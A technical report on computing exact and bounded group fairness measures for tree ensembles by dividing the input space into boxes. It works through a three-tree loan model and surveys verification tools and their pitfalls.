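# Computing bounds on group fairness measures of tree ensembles by dividing the input space into boxes

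## Tree ensembles and the fairness measures computed on them

Group fairness measures compare how a decision procedure treats different groups of people, for example the shares of women and men it approves for a loan. A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model made of many decision trees, each a short series of threshold tests such as "income below 300". The thresholds divide the space of possible inputs into rectangular regions, or boxes, and the ensemble makes the same decision for every input in a box. If the probability of each box within a group is known, adding up the probabilities of the approved boxes gives the group's exact approval rate. Examining only some of the boxes still gives a lower and an upper bound on that rate. The approach comes from program verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of software instead of only testing for them.

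### Trees, forests and boosted ensembles

Each internal node of a decision tree, including the root, has a test on one feature of the input. An input starts at the root and moves left if it passes the test and right if it fails, until it reaches a leaf. The number stored at that leaf, called the leaf value, is the tree's output.

A tree ensemble sends the same input $x$ through $m$ trees and combines the $m$ leaf values $T_1(x),\dots,T_m(x)$. A random forest averages them and gives the favourable decision if

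$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} T_j(x) > \frac{1}{2}.$$

A gradient-boosted ensemble adds its trees' outputs and passes the sum through the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The decision is again favourable above one half, which means the sum must be positive, since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. A forest grows its trees independently on random resamples of the data, while boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

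Models that assess loan or job applicants usually take each person as a row in a table, with columns such as income, age and years of experience, and trees suit data of that shape. According to *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026), boosted trees were the state of the art on tables for many years, particularly in industry, and remain a strong and widely used baseline. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) justify their choice of trees partly by citing studies from 2021 and 2022 in which trees beat neural networks on tabular data. That argument is somewhat weaker now that there are neural networks pretrained on large collections of tables, with TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 in the lead according to *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026). Trees can no longer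 be assumed to be the most accurate model.

Many firms still use tree ensembles. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI. Transformer-based models came next with 10%, followed closely by random forests and decision trees. These figures cover all uses, from fraud detection to internal IT. For credit scoring, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, found that tree-based models were the main type at 13 banks that European supervisors had invited to workshops, though they warn against generalising from such a small sample.

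### A three-tree loan ensemble

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their tool, BoxQTE, on a toy gradient-boosted ensemble that decides loan applications, and this report uses the same ensemble throughout. It has three features: income, a real number from 0 to 1,000; race, a category code from 0 to 4; and age, a whole number from 0 to 100. Its three trees have nine leaves in total.

| Tree | Condition for reaching the leaf | Leaf value |
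|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | income below 300, race below 2 | −0.17 |
| $T_1$ | income at least 300, race below 2 | 0.85 |
| $T_1$ | race at least 2 | −0.02 |
| $T_2$ | income below 600, race below 3 | 0.70 |
| $T_2$ | income below 600, race at least 3 | 1.62 |
| $T_2$ | income at least 600, age below 50 | −0.19 |
| $T_2$ | income at least 600, age at least 50 | 1.75 |
| $T_3$ | age below 50 | 0.72 |
| $T_3$ | age at least 50 | −1.30 |

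The model approves a loan when the sum of its trees' outputs is positive. For an applicant with income 500, race code 1 and age 40, the three trees output 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72. The sum is 2.27, and its sigmoid is about 0.91, so the applicant gets the loan.

Even this small ensemble is hard to judge by eye. Income at or above 600 lowers the second tree's output for a younger applicant and raises it for an older one. Two trees use race, and they have different cut-off points. The ensembles in the same authors' experiments had 50 trees, each with up to three tests on the path to a leaf and therefore up to eight leaves.

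### Measures that compare groups

Write $f(x) = 1$ for the favourable decision and $A$ for the protected attribute, a feature such as sex, race or age on which decisions should not depend. The selection rate of group $a$ is the probability that a member of the group receives the favourable decision:

$$p_a = \Pr[f(x) = 1 \mid A = a].$$

Demographic parity requires groups to have equal, or nearly equal, selection rates. One can express the departure from it as the difference between the rates, $p_a - p_b$, or as their ratio, $p_a / p_b$. The choice matters most when few people are selected. Rates of 2% and 4% differ by two percentage points, as do rates of 90% and 92%, but the first pair has a ratio of 0.5 and the second a ratio of 0.98. The ratio is undefined if nobody in group $b$ is selected.

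Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, divide the minority's rate by the majority's and require the ratio to be at least $1 - c$ for a chosen tolerance $c$. This test is one-sided, so a model that strongly favours the minority passes it. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, point out that adding an upper limit on the ratio would force the two rates to be similar.

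A tolerance of $c = 0.2$ gives the four-fifths rule, which comes from American employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A group $a$ therefore meets the rule if

$$\frac{p_a}{\max_b p_b} \ge 0.8.$$

The comparison is always with the most successful group, whichever that happens to be.

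The guidelines that contain the rule date from 1978, and the US government is now moving to withdraw them. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management removed its references to them effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review. The commission's agenda, quoted in the National Law Review, projected that the change would take effect in January 2027. Fairness researchers use 0.8 as a conventional threshold, and the mathematics does not depend on its legal status.

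Demographic parity disregards whether applicants deserve the decision. Equal opportunity restricts the comparison to those who do. With $Q = 1$ for a qualified person, it requires

$$\frac{\Pr[f(x)=1 \mid A = a,\ Q = 1]}{\Pr[f(x)=1 \mid A = b,\ Q = 1]} \ge 1 - c.$$

The extra condition is easy to state but hard to apply, because qualification is usually not among the features that the trees take as input. Someone therefore has to specify its joint distribution with income, age and race. In lending, "qualified" naturally means "would repay", and a lender learns this only about the people it lent to.

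### The flip rate

BoxQTE computes something of another kind. Zhao and colleagues take from earlier work on neural networks an individual fairness measure: the proportion of inputs for which changing the protected attribute leaves the decision as it was. One minus that proportion is the flip rate,

$$\Pr\big[\text{some } x' \text{ differs from } x \text{ only in the protected attribute, and } f(x') \ne f(x)\big].$$

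Demographic parity compares two groups of people, so it also reflects any differences in income or age between them. The flip rate compares each applicant with a copy that differs only in the protected attribute.

An invented file of eight applicants to the loan ensemble illustrates the contrast. Four have race code 1 and four have race code 2, and the two groups have identical incomes and ages. The last column gives the sum each applicant would get with the same income and age but race code 3, which nobody in the file has.

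| Income | Age | Sum, race 1 | Sum, race 2 | Sum, race 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
| 500 | 60 | 0.25 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 60 | −0.77 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 700 | 60 | 1.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The ensemble approves loans for three of the four applicants with race code 1 and two of the four with race code 2. The selection rates are therefore 0.75 and 0.50, with a difference of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.67, well below four-fifths. The flip rate over the same eight applicants is 0.5. The decisions for the two applicants with income 500 and age 60 would reverse if they exchanged race codes. The two applicants with income 200 are rejected but would be approved under race code 3. These last two account for half of the flips but do not contribute to the difference in selection rates, because the ensemble rejects both.

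### The input distribution

Every probability above depends on an input distribution, which specifies how often each input occurs. The same trees can satisfy demographic parity under one distribution and violate it under another. In the loan ensemble, the third tree contributes 0.72 for anyone under 50, while the first can subtract at most 0.17 and the second at most 0.19. The sum is therefore at least 0.36, so everyone under 50 gets a loan. If all of a lender's applicants are under 50, the selection rate is 1 in every group and the ratio is 1, although the same ensemble had a ratio of 0.67 on the eight-person file.

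The simplest choice is to use the rows of a dataset, giving each of the $n$ rows probability $1/n$, as in the example just given. Running the model on every row and counting then gives the exact selection rate in the time it takes to make $n$ predictions, without any need for boxes. However, the result describes only the people in the dataset. If the dataset has twelve members of some group, a single changed decision moves the group's selection rate by more than eight percentage points. Combinations of features that happen to be missing from the dataset get probability zero.

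A probability model, typically fitted to data, fills in the missing combinations by assigning a probability to every possible input. Albarghouthi and colleagues call it a population model and write it as a short program that generates random people. In a hiring example from Bastani and colleagues, half of the candidates are men. College rank (lower is better) follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10 for both men and women. Years of experience follow a normal distribution with mean 15 for men and 10 for women, and standard deviation 5 for both. The classifier offers a job to anyone whose college ranks fifth or better or who has more than five years of experience, so it is equivalent to a single decision tree with three leaves. Under these distributions, the selection rates are about 97.8% for men and 84.5% for women. The ratio is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths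 rule.

That tree does not use gender as a feature, so its flip rate is exactly zero. The whole gap between men and women comes from the population model, in which women have less experience, so even a precise flip rate could not reveal it.

A population model allows infinitely many inputs, or at least far too many to run through the ensemble one by one, so dividing the input space into boxes becomes useful. The drawback is that somebody has to choose and defend the population model.

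The uniform distribution avoids that choice by treating all possible inputs as equally likely. The probability of a set of inputs is then its share of the input space, which is how Zhao and colleagues define their measure. The uniform distribution requires only the range of each feature. However, it gives a three-year-old with an income of 900 the same weight as a forty-year-old with an income of 300, so a flip rate of 2% under this distribution does not mean that the decision would change for 2% of actual applicants.

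The uniform distribution also makes all features independent of one another, which is a drawback for group measures. If we limit the feature ranges in the hiring example and apply the uniform distribution, men and women have the same spread of experience, so the ratio is exactly 1. This removes any disparity that arises through a feature correlated with group membership, and such disparities are a large part of what people want a group measure to detect.

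### Guaranteed bounds and confidence intervals

Computing a fairness measure exactly can take too long, and the practical alternative is to compute a lower and an upper bound on it. There are two ways to do this, and they support different claims.

Suppose a computation has processed regions of the input space that hold 90% of a group's probability, with 60% in regions the model approves and 30% in regions it rejects. The remaining 10% could be all rejections or all approvals, so the group's selection rate is between 0.60 and 0.70. These bounds are guaranteed if the input distribution is correct. Processing more regions narrows the gap between them. Bounds that hold whenever the computation stops, and tighten as it runs, are called anytime bounds.

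A confidence interval is computed from a random sample. If an analyst draws 1,000 members of the group from the same distribution and the model approves 650 of them, the usual 95% interval for the approval rate runs from about 0.62 to 0.68. This is narrower than the guaranteed bound in this example and much easier to compute, because the analyst doesn't have to look inside the model. But if the sampling were repeated many times, only about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate, and the analyst can't tell from a particular interval whether it is one of them.

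Bastani and colleagues built VeriFair, a tool that uses sampling to check whether a fairness requirement holds and gives the right answer with probability at least $1 - \Delta$. In an experiment on a large neural network, they set $\Delta$ to $10^{-10}$. For most purposes an auditor could treat such a small chance of error as zero, so an argument for using boxes instead of sampling must also have other reasons.

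Neither kind of enclosure has to be tight to be useful, because the decision often depends on whether the measure is above or below a threshold. FairSquare, a tool by Albarghouthi and colleagues, computes guaranteed bounds on the ratio of selection rates. They ran it on a small hiring program with a required ratio above 0.9. The upper bound fell below 0.9, which proved that the program violated the requirement while the exact ratio was still unknown. They then changed the program to give years of experience five times the weight, and the lower bound rose past 0.9, which proved that the new version complied.

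## How the trees together divide the input space into boxes

A guaranteed bound requires regions of the input space where the ensemble's decision is known and constant. The tests inside the trees divide the space into such regions.

### From tests to boxes

At the root of a tree, no test has excluded anything yet, so the root's region is the whole input space: one interval for each feature. A test such as "income below 300" cuts one interval in two and leaves the others as they were. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give the update rule. For tests of the form $x_t < \eta$, a node with the interval $[l_t, r_t)$ for feature $t$ gives its children

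$$[l_t,\ \min(r_t,\eta)) \quad\text{(left)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad [\max(l_t,\eta),\ r_t) \quad\text{(right)}.$$

The path to a leaf, however long, gives one interval per feature. The product of these intervals is the leaf box, the set of all inputs that reach the leaf. A feature that the path never tests keeps its full range.

The intersection of two boxes is also a box, because one can intersect them one feature at a time. If we take one leaf from each of the $m$ trees and write $[l_i^{(j)}, r_i^{(j)})$ for the interval of feature $i$ in the leaf box from tree $j$, the intersection is

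$$B = \prod_i \big[\max_j l_i^{(j)},\ \min_j r_i^{(j)}\big).$$

If the lower end is not below the upper end for at least one feature, no input can reach all the chosen leaves and the combination is empty. Otherwise, $B$ is an ensemble box. For example, the applicant with income 500, race code 1 and age 40 belongs to the box with income from 300 to below 600, race 0 or 1, and age below 50.

Researchers use several names for these boxes or the leaf combinations that define them, including path tuples, output configurations and equivalence classes. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) confirms that output configurations and equivalence classes correspond to each other.

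### Why the boxes form a partition

Calculating group rates depends on three facts about ensemble boxes. Zhao and colleagues state these facts as a lemma, which they say is implicit in the work of Chen and colleagues.

The ensemble boxes cover the input space. Any input reaches a leaf in every tree, so it lies in the intersection of those leaves' boxes, which is an ensemble box.

*No two boxes overlap.* Two different ensemble boxes use different leaves in at least one tree, so an input in both boxes would have to reach two leaves of that tree. This is impossible because each test sends an input only one way.

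*The output is constant on each box.* All inputs in a box reach the same leaf of every tree, so each tree gives them the same value. The sum or average of these values is therefore also the same, and so is the decision.

Every input therefore belongs to exactly one box and gets that box's decision. The proof doesn't depend on how the training algorithm grew the trees, and it applies to both random forests and boosted ensembles.

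### The twelve boxes of the loan ensemble

The three trees have 3, 4 and 2 leaves, which makes $3 \times 4 \times 2 = 24$ leaf combinations. Twelve of them are non-empty.

| Income | Race | Age | Leaf values | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 300 | 0–1 | below 50 | −0.17 + 0.70 + 0.72 | 1.25 | approve |
| below 300 | 0–1 | at least 50 | −0.17 + 0.70 − 1.30 | −0.77 | refuse |
| 300 to below 600 | 0–1 | below 50 | 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.72 | 2.27 | approve |
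| 300 to below 600 | 0–1 | at least 50 | 0.85 + 0.70 − 1.30 | 0.25 | approve |
| at least 600 | 0–1 | below 50 | 0.85 − 0.19 + 0.72 | 1.38 | approve |
| at least 600 | 0–1 | at least 50 | 0.85 + 1.75 − 1.30 | 1.30 | approve |
| below 600 | 2 | below 50 | −0.02 + 0.70 + 0.72 | 1.40 | approve |
| below 600 | 2 | at least 50 | −0.02 + 0.70 − 1.30 | −0.62 | refuse |
| below 600 | 3–4 | below 50 | −0.02 + 1.62 + 0.72 | 2.32 | approve |
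| below 600 | 3–4 | at least 50 | −0.02 + 1.62 − 1.30 | 0.30 | approve |
| at least 600 | 2–4 | below 50 | −0.02 − 0.19 + 0.72 | 0.51 | approve |
| at least 600 | 2–4 | at least 50 | −0.02 + 1.75 − 1.30 | 0.43 | approve |

The model rejects applicants aged 50 or over if they have race code 0 or 1 and income below 300, or race code 2 and income below 600. It approves everyone else. For example, a sixty-year-old with an income of 400 gets the loan unless their race code is 2. This pattern is much easier to see from the list than from the nine leaves.

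A selection rate depends only on the decisions, not on the sums, so computing it requires fewer boxes than the list contains. For example, one could merge the six boxes for applicants under 50, and a single tree with six leaves can reproduce every decision in the table. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest such tree for a given ensemble. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and that even checking whether a proposed tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard. Box methods therefore usually start from the finer division that the trees already provide.

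### Listing the boxes one tree at a time

Trying all leaf combinations is hopeless for an ensemble of realistic size. The standard remedy, which both Chen and colleagues and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, set out in pseudocode, is to add one tree at a time:

1. Start with the leaf boxes of the first tree.
2. Intersect every box on the list with every leaf box of the next tree.
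3. Keep the non-empty intersections and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no trees remain.

Empty intersections can safely be discarded early because they stay empty when intersected with anything else. If each box is stored with the sum of its leaf values so far, the final list also contains the ensemble's outputs.

In the loan ensemble, the first two trees give 12 intersections, of which 8 are non-empty. Intersecting those 8 with the two leaves of the third tree gives 16 more, of which 12 are non-empty. This takes 28 intersections in total, compared with 48 if each of the 24 combinations is built separately. The reduction is much larger with more trees. In an ensemble of 50 trees with eight leaves each, one empty intersection between a leaf of the first tree and a leaf of the second eliminates $8^{48}$ combinations.

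The order in which the trees are combined affects the number of intersections to compute but not the final list of boxes. In the loan ensemble, combining the second and third trees before adding the first takes 26 intersections, while adding the second tree last takes 30.

The procedure above keeps all the partial boxes in memory. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), a tool built for safety-critical software that works depth-first instead. VoTE starts with the whole input space and an output of zero, and follows one path through the first tree to a leaf. It adds the leaf value to the output, carries the narrowed box into the second tree, and continues through the remaining trees. If a test leaves no inputs on one side, VoTE skips the branch on that side. After the last tree, it passes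 the finished box and its output to a checker and backtracks to the next untried branch.

VoTE tries the smaller side of each split first, which is meant to reach contradictions sooner. This made it up to 12 times as fast as always trying the left side first when it checked whether small changes to images of handwritten digits could alter their classification. In a check that had to go through every box, it was only 1.0 to 1.2 times as fast. Computing a fairness measure to completion is closer to the second case.

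Another approach uses an SMT solver, a program that finds a solution to a formula mixing logic and arithmetic or determines that none exists. Zhao and colleagues encode the trees as such a formula, with extra variables that record which leaf the input reaches in each tree. Each time the solver returns an input, their tool records its leaf combination, adds a constraint that forbids this combination, and runs the solver again, until no solutions remain. The added constraints may slow the solver down, so the tool splits a task into smaller ones once there are more than 100 of these constraints.

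Solvers can also answer some yes-or-no questions without listing the boxes, such as whether any input violates a requirement. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) encodes a 100-tree model for predicting ground movement and checks all of the model's regions in one solver query. Computing a selection rate, however, requires the total probability of the approved inputs, which a single yes-or-no answer can't provide.

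### Overlapping leaves as a graph

Chen and colleagues also describe finding ensemble boxes as a graph problem. Each leaf of each tree is a node, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge joins leaves from different trees. The graph for the loan ensemble has 9 nodes and 20 edges, which join 20 of the 26 pairs of leaves from different trees.

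A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined by an edge. An ensemble box gives a clique with one leaf from each tree, because any two leaves that share an input overlap. It is less obvious that every such clique gives an ensemble box, since shapes can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. For example, three long thin rectangles laid out as the sides of a triangle overlap in pairs but have no point in common.

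If every two boxes in a set of axis-aligned boxes overlap, then all of them share a common region. On any one feature, the boxes are intervals that overlap in pairs. Let $l^*$ be the largest lower end and $r^*$ the smallest upper end. The interval that starts at $l^*$ overlaps the one that ends at $r^*$, so $l^* < r^*$, and everything from $l^*$ up to $r^*$ lies in all the intervals. Applying this argument to every feature gives a non-empty box shared by all the leaf boxes. Ensemble boxes are therefore exactly the cliques with one leaf from each tree, and these are the largest cliques the graph can have. The loan ensemble's graph contains twelve triangles, one for each row of the table.

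A program can therefore work out in advance which pairs of leaves overlap and then use existing algorithms for finding cliques. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, build their tool Veritas on the same graph. Veritas builds up a clique by adding one leaf from each tree, and they prove that this search space contains every ensemble box and no invalid combinations. Veritas normally searches for the box with the highest or lowest output, so it can skip much of the graph by bounding how much the remaining trees could add to the output.

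### How fast the number of boxes grows

Adding a tree never reduces the number of boxes. As Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point out, the leaves of the new tree cover the whole input space, so each existing box overlaps at least one of them. In the worst case, every existing box overlaps every new leaf, which multiplies the number of boxes by the number of new leaves. Fifty trees with eight leaves each have $8^{50}$ leaf combinations, or about $10^{45}$.

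The thresholds impose a separate limit. If every threshold is extended across the entire input space, the result is a grid, and the decision is constant inside each grid cell. Vidal and colleagues give the number of cells as

$$\prod_i (h_i + 1),$$

where $h_i$ is the number of distinct thresholds on feature $i$. The loan ensemble has two thresholds for income, two for race and one for age, which makes $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ cells. The edges of an ensemble box always lie on thresholds or on the limits of the input space, so each box consists of whole cells and there can't be more boxes than cells. Six of the twelve loan boxes contain one cell and six contain two. Some counting methods encode the cells as Boolean formulas instead of listing boxes.

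For large ensembles with few features, the grid limit is much lower than the number of leaf combinations. A tree with eight leaves has seven tests, so fifty such trees have at most 350 thresholds. The grid has the most cells when the thresholds are spread evenly over the features. With 6 features, as in the COMPAS data on reoffending that Zhao and colleagues use, the maximum is about $4 \times 10^{10}$ cells. With 13 features, as in their census data, it is about $6 \times 10^{18}$. Real ensembles have fewer cells, because trees often repeat thresholds and a two-valued feature such as sex needs only one threshold.

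The time bound that Chen and colleagues prove for checking an ensemble of $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features has the same two parts:

$$\min\{O(n^K),\ O((2Kn)^d)\}.$$

The number of trees is the exponent in one term, and the number of features in the other. If the number of features is small and fixed, the time grows only polynomially as trees are added. Without that restriction, checking whether a small change to an input can alter the decision is already NP-complete, and computing exact selection rates is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

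### Counts on trained ensembles

Real ensembles have far fewer boxes than leaf combinations, but the number of boxes still rises quickly as trees are added. In *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Perini and colleagues counted the boxes of boosted ensembles trained on Californian house prices, with eight features and trees of depth at most 5. Six trees had 62,248 boxes, seven had 173,826 and eight had 385,214. Eight trees of this depth can have up to $32^8$ leaf combinations, about a trillion. The seventh tree multiplied the number of boxes by 2.8 and the eighth by 2.2, while the theoretical maximum for each added tree is 32.

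The dataset has only 20,600 rows, so at least 94% of the boxes in the eight-tree ensemble contain no data. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada restrict their search to the boxes that do contain data, which can't outnumber the rows. This suits their purpose of finding a realistic change that would alter a person's result. Under a population model, however, boxes without data can have positive probability, so leaving them out would make a selection rate wrong.

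Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested VoTE on models that predict collisions between two vehicles from six inputs. The number of boxes grew exponentially with the number of trees, but by a smaller factor with each added tree. To check that the boosted models' outputs were valid probabilities, VoTE had to go through all the boxes. On a desktop computer, this took 2 seconds for 20 trees of depth 5, about 15 minutes for 25 trees of depth 10, and nearly two and a half hours for 25 trees of depth 15.

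On handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as features, VoTE could list all the boxes for up to four trees of depth 10, but the researchers stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours. Trees that test different pixels seldom impose conflicting conditions, so few combinations of their leaves are empty. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also found that a handful of fully grown trees in a random forest produced more than a million boxes. They concluded that exhaustive search is intractable unless the forest is impractically small.

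*OC-space*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that listing every box is often feasible despite the exponential worst case. Once the boxes are listed, a wide variety of verification tasks take time linear or quadratic in the number of boxes. In some cases this general approach was faster than tools designed for one task. The earlier counts suggest that listing every box is feasible mainly for shallow trees on tables with few features, which can include credit and hiring models.

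Computing a selection rate takes linear time because it requires one visit to each box. A flip rate relates each box to others that an applicant could enter by changing the protected attribute. Comparing every pair of boxes would take quadratic time, and the eight-tree housing model already has about 150 billion ordered pairs. *OC-space* speeds up its searches with spatial indexes, data structures that find the boxes near a given region without scanning the whole list.

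### Where implementations go wrong

The proof that the boxes form a partition assumes that the program's boxes match the deployed model exactly. Mismatches occur most often at the edges of boxes. Chen and colleagues use "at most" tests, so their intervals include the upper end, while Zhao and colleagues use "less than", so theirs include the lower end. If income has a continuous distribution, confusing the two tests on income does not change the probability of a box. But reading "age below 50" as "age at most 50" puts every fifty-year-old in the wrong box.

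The leaves' ranges must also include a feature's upper limit if the feature can take that value. In an example formula in their appendix, Zhao and colleagues give one leaf of the first loan tree an income range from 300 up to but not including 1,000, although an income of exactly 1,000 is allowed. An applicant with that income and race code 1 then matches no leaf of the tree. The formula fixes the tree's output only when some leaf's conditions hold, so an SMT solver could assign this applicant any output and report a decision that the model never makes.

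With whole-number features, the size of a box is the number of values it contains, not the length of its interval. If race is coded from 0 to 4, code 2 is one of five codes, or 20%, but the interval from 2 to 3 is 25% of the interval from 0 to 4. An interval such as 2.3 to 2.7 has positive length but contains no whole number. If the tests are of the form "less than", rounding every threshold up to a whole number before intersecting avoids these empty boxes.

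Many data pipelines replace a categorical feature with several yes-or-no features, one per value, which Devos and colleagues handle with a threshold of 0.5. Five race codes become five such features with 32 possible combinations. Only 5 of these describe a person, so the other 27 must get probability zero. Some libraries instead let a tree test whether a category belongs to a chosen set. Any two of the sets {0, 1}, {1, 2} and {0, 2} share an element, but no element is in all three, so the clique argument fails. Adding one tree at a time still works because it tracks the full intersection.

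Missing values break the clique argument in the same way. XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, stores at each test which branch an input should take if it lacks the feature. "Missing" then acts as an extra value outside every interval, and two leaves may overlap only at that value. A program that ignores missing values will assign no box to applicants with incomplete forms, and a lender may well have many of them.

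Finally, computers round when they add, so a computed sum can differ slightly from the exact one. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani made VoTE use 32-bit numbers and the same order of operations as the libraries that trained its models, because dividing each tree's output before adding can give a slightly different result from dividing the sum. For $m$ trees, the error in a 32-bit sum is at most roughly $(m-1)\,2^{-24}\sum_j |T_j(x)|$. In the loan ensemble this is less than one millionth, too little to change any decision, since the sum closest to zero is 0.25. With millions of boxes, though, some sums may be close enough to the threshold for rounding to reverse the decision, and some may equal it exactly. An analyst can settle these cases by running the deployed model on one input from each doubtful box, since every other input in the box gets the same result.

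## Exact selection rates from the probability of each box

The ensemble boxes cover the input space without overlapping, and the decision is constant on each of them. A group's selection rate is therefore a plain sum:

$$p_a = \sum_{B\,:\,f(B)=1} \Pr[x \in B \mid A = a],$$

where $f(B)$ is the decision that every input in $B$ receives. If the model refuses few applicants, it is quicker to add up the refusing boxes and subtract the total from 1.

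Some boxes contain members of more than one group. In the loan ensemble, one box holds everyone under 50 with an income of at least 600 and a race code from 2 to 4. To compare code 2 with codes 3 and 4, an analyst cuts this box between codes 2 and 3. Both pieces keep the original decision, and each contains members of only one group. With three groups (codes 0–1, code 2 and codes 3–4), cutting raises the number of boxes from 12 to 14. Alternatively, for each group, the analyst can fix the protected attribute, delete every branch that the group cannot reach, and then list the boxes of the smaller ensemble.

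If the trees never test the protected attribute, members of any group can fall in any box. Any gap in selection rates then comes from differences between groups in the probability of each box, as in the hiring example. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, computed such a gap exactly, though for a neural network. They generated synthetic records in which women tended to earn lower hourly wages, and fitted a population model that included sex. They trained a small network to predict high incomes from working hours, experience and hourly wage. As the network became more accurate, its demographic parity ratio fell sharply.

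Some programs for computing probabilities return joint probabilities, such as the chance that an applicant is in group $a$ and gets approved. Albarghouthi and colleagues rewrite the requirement on the ratio to suit them:

$$\frac{\Pr[f(x)=1,\ A=a]\cdot\Pr[A=b]}{\Pr[f(x)=1,\ A=b]\cdot\Pr[A=a]} > 1-c.$$

### The loan ensemble's selection rates

Suppose income is uniform from 0 to 1,000, age is uniform from 0 to 100, and both are independent of race. The thresholds divide applicants into six combinations of income and age.

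| Income | Age | Probability | Race 0–1 | Race 2 | Race 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 300 | below 50 | 0.15 | approve | approve | approve |
| below 300 | at least 50 | 0.15 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 300 to below 600 | below 50 | 0.15 | approve | approve | approve |
| 300 to below 600 | at least 50 | 0.15 | approve | refuse | approve |
| at least 600 | below 50 | 0.20 | approve | approve | approve |
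| at least 600 | at least 50 | 0.20 | approve | approve | approve |
| **Selection rate** | | | **0.85** | **0.70** | **1.00** |

The selection rates for codes 0–1 and code 2 differ by 0.15, and their ratio is about 0.82, just above four-fifths. However, the four-fifths rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, which here is codes 3–4. Code 2 fails that comparison with a ratio of 0.70. Comparing code 2 with everyone else requires the group sizes, because the rate of a merged group is an average weighted by size. If all five codes are equally common, everyone else has a rate of 0.925, and the ratio is 0.76.

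These figures are for continuous ages. With whole-number ages, 51 of the 101 possible values are at least 50, so the rates for codes 0–1 and code 2 drop slightly, to 0.849 and 0.697.

### One pass over the leaves of a single tree

A single tree needs no intersections, because the decision is already constant within each leaf box. A program visits each approving leaf once and adds the leaf's probability to the total of every group that can reach it.

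*Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2020) builds on this calculation in FairRepair, a tool that edits an unfair tree until it is fair. FairRepair intersects each leaf box with each group and collects the pieces in one set per group. It weights each piece by the fraction of the dataset's points inside it. A group's "passing rate", or selection rate, is the share of its weight that lies in approving pieces. Under FairRepair's definition, a tree is fair if no group's passing rate is below a fraction $c$ of any other's.

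To repair a tree, FairRepair first computes the smallest changes in the passing rates that would meet this requirement. An SMT solver then searches for pieces whose outcomes it can flip to produce those changes. If whole pieces are too coarse, the tool splits them and tries again. On a dataset of 48,842 people, it repaired decision trees in under five minutes on average.

Because each piece belongs to one group, FairRepair can approve women and refuse men in the same region. Zhang and colleagues consider this separate treatment a reasonable way to achieve group fairness. But it makes the decision depend on sex for otherwise identical applicants, so a repair can close the parity gap while raising the flip rate.

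FairRepair weights each box by the number of data points in it, so it needs no population model. It uses boxes only to identify which regions to change. A forest of 30 trees with 6,000 paths each has far too many intersections to list, so FairRepair starts from the data points and keeps only the intersections that contain at least one.

### The probability of one box

Under a population model, each box needs a probability of its own, and the work involved depends on how the model links the features.

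Independent features are the easiest case. Let $F_i(t)$ be the probability that feature $i$ is below $t$. This is the cumulative distribution function, except that the usual definition has "at most $t$", which matters only for features with discrete values. The probability of a box with intervals $[l_i, r_i)$ is

$$\Pr[x \in B] = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \big(F_i(r_i) - F_i(l_i)\big).$$

A feature that the box leaves unrestricted contributes a factor of 1. The interval ends are always thresholds or limits of the input space, so a program can compute every value of $F_i$ once and store it. Computing the probability of a box then takes at most $d$ subtractions and $d$ multiplications. FairSquare also uses boxes because their probabilities are simple to compute, but it accepts regions of any shape and must first cut them into boxes. Trees that test one feature at each node don't need this step because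 their splits already divide the input space into boxes.

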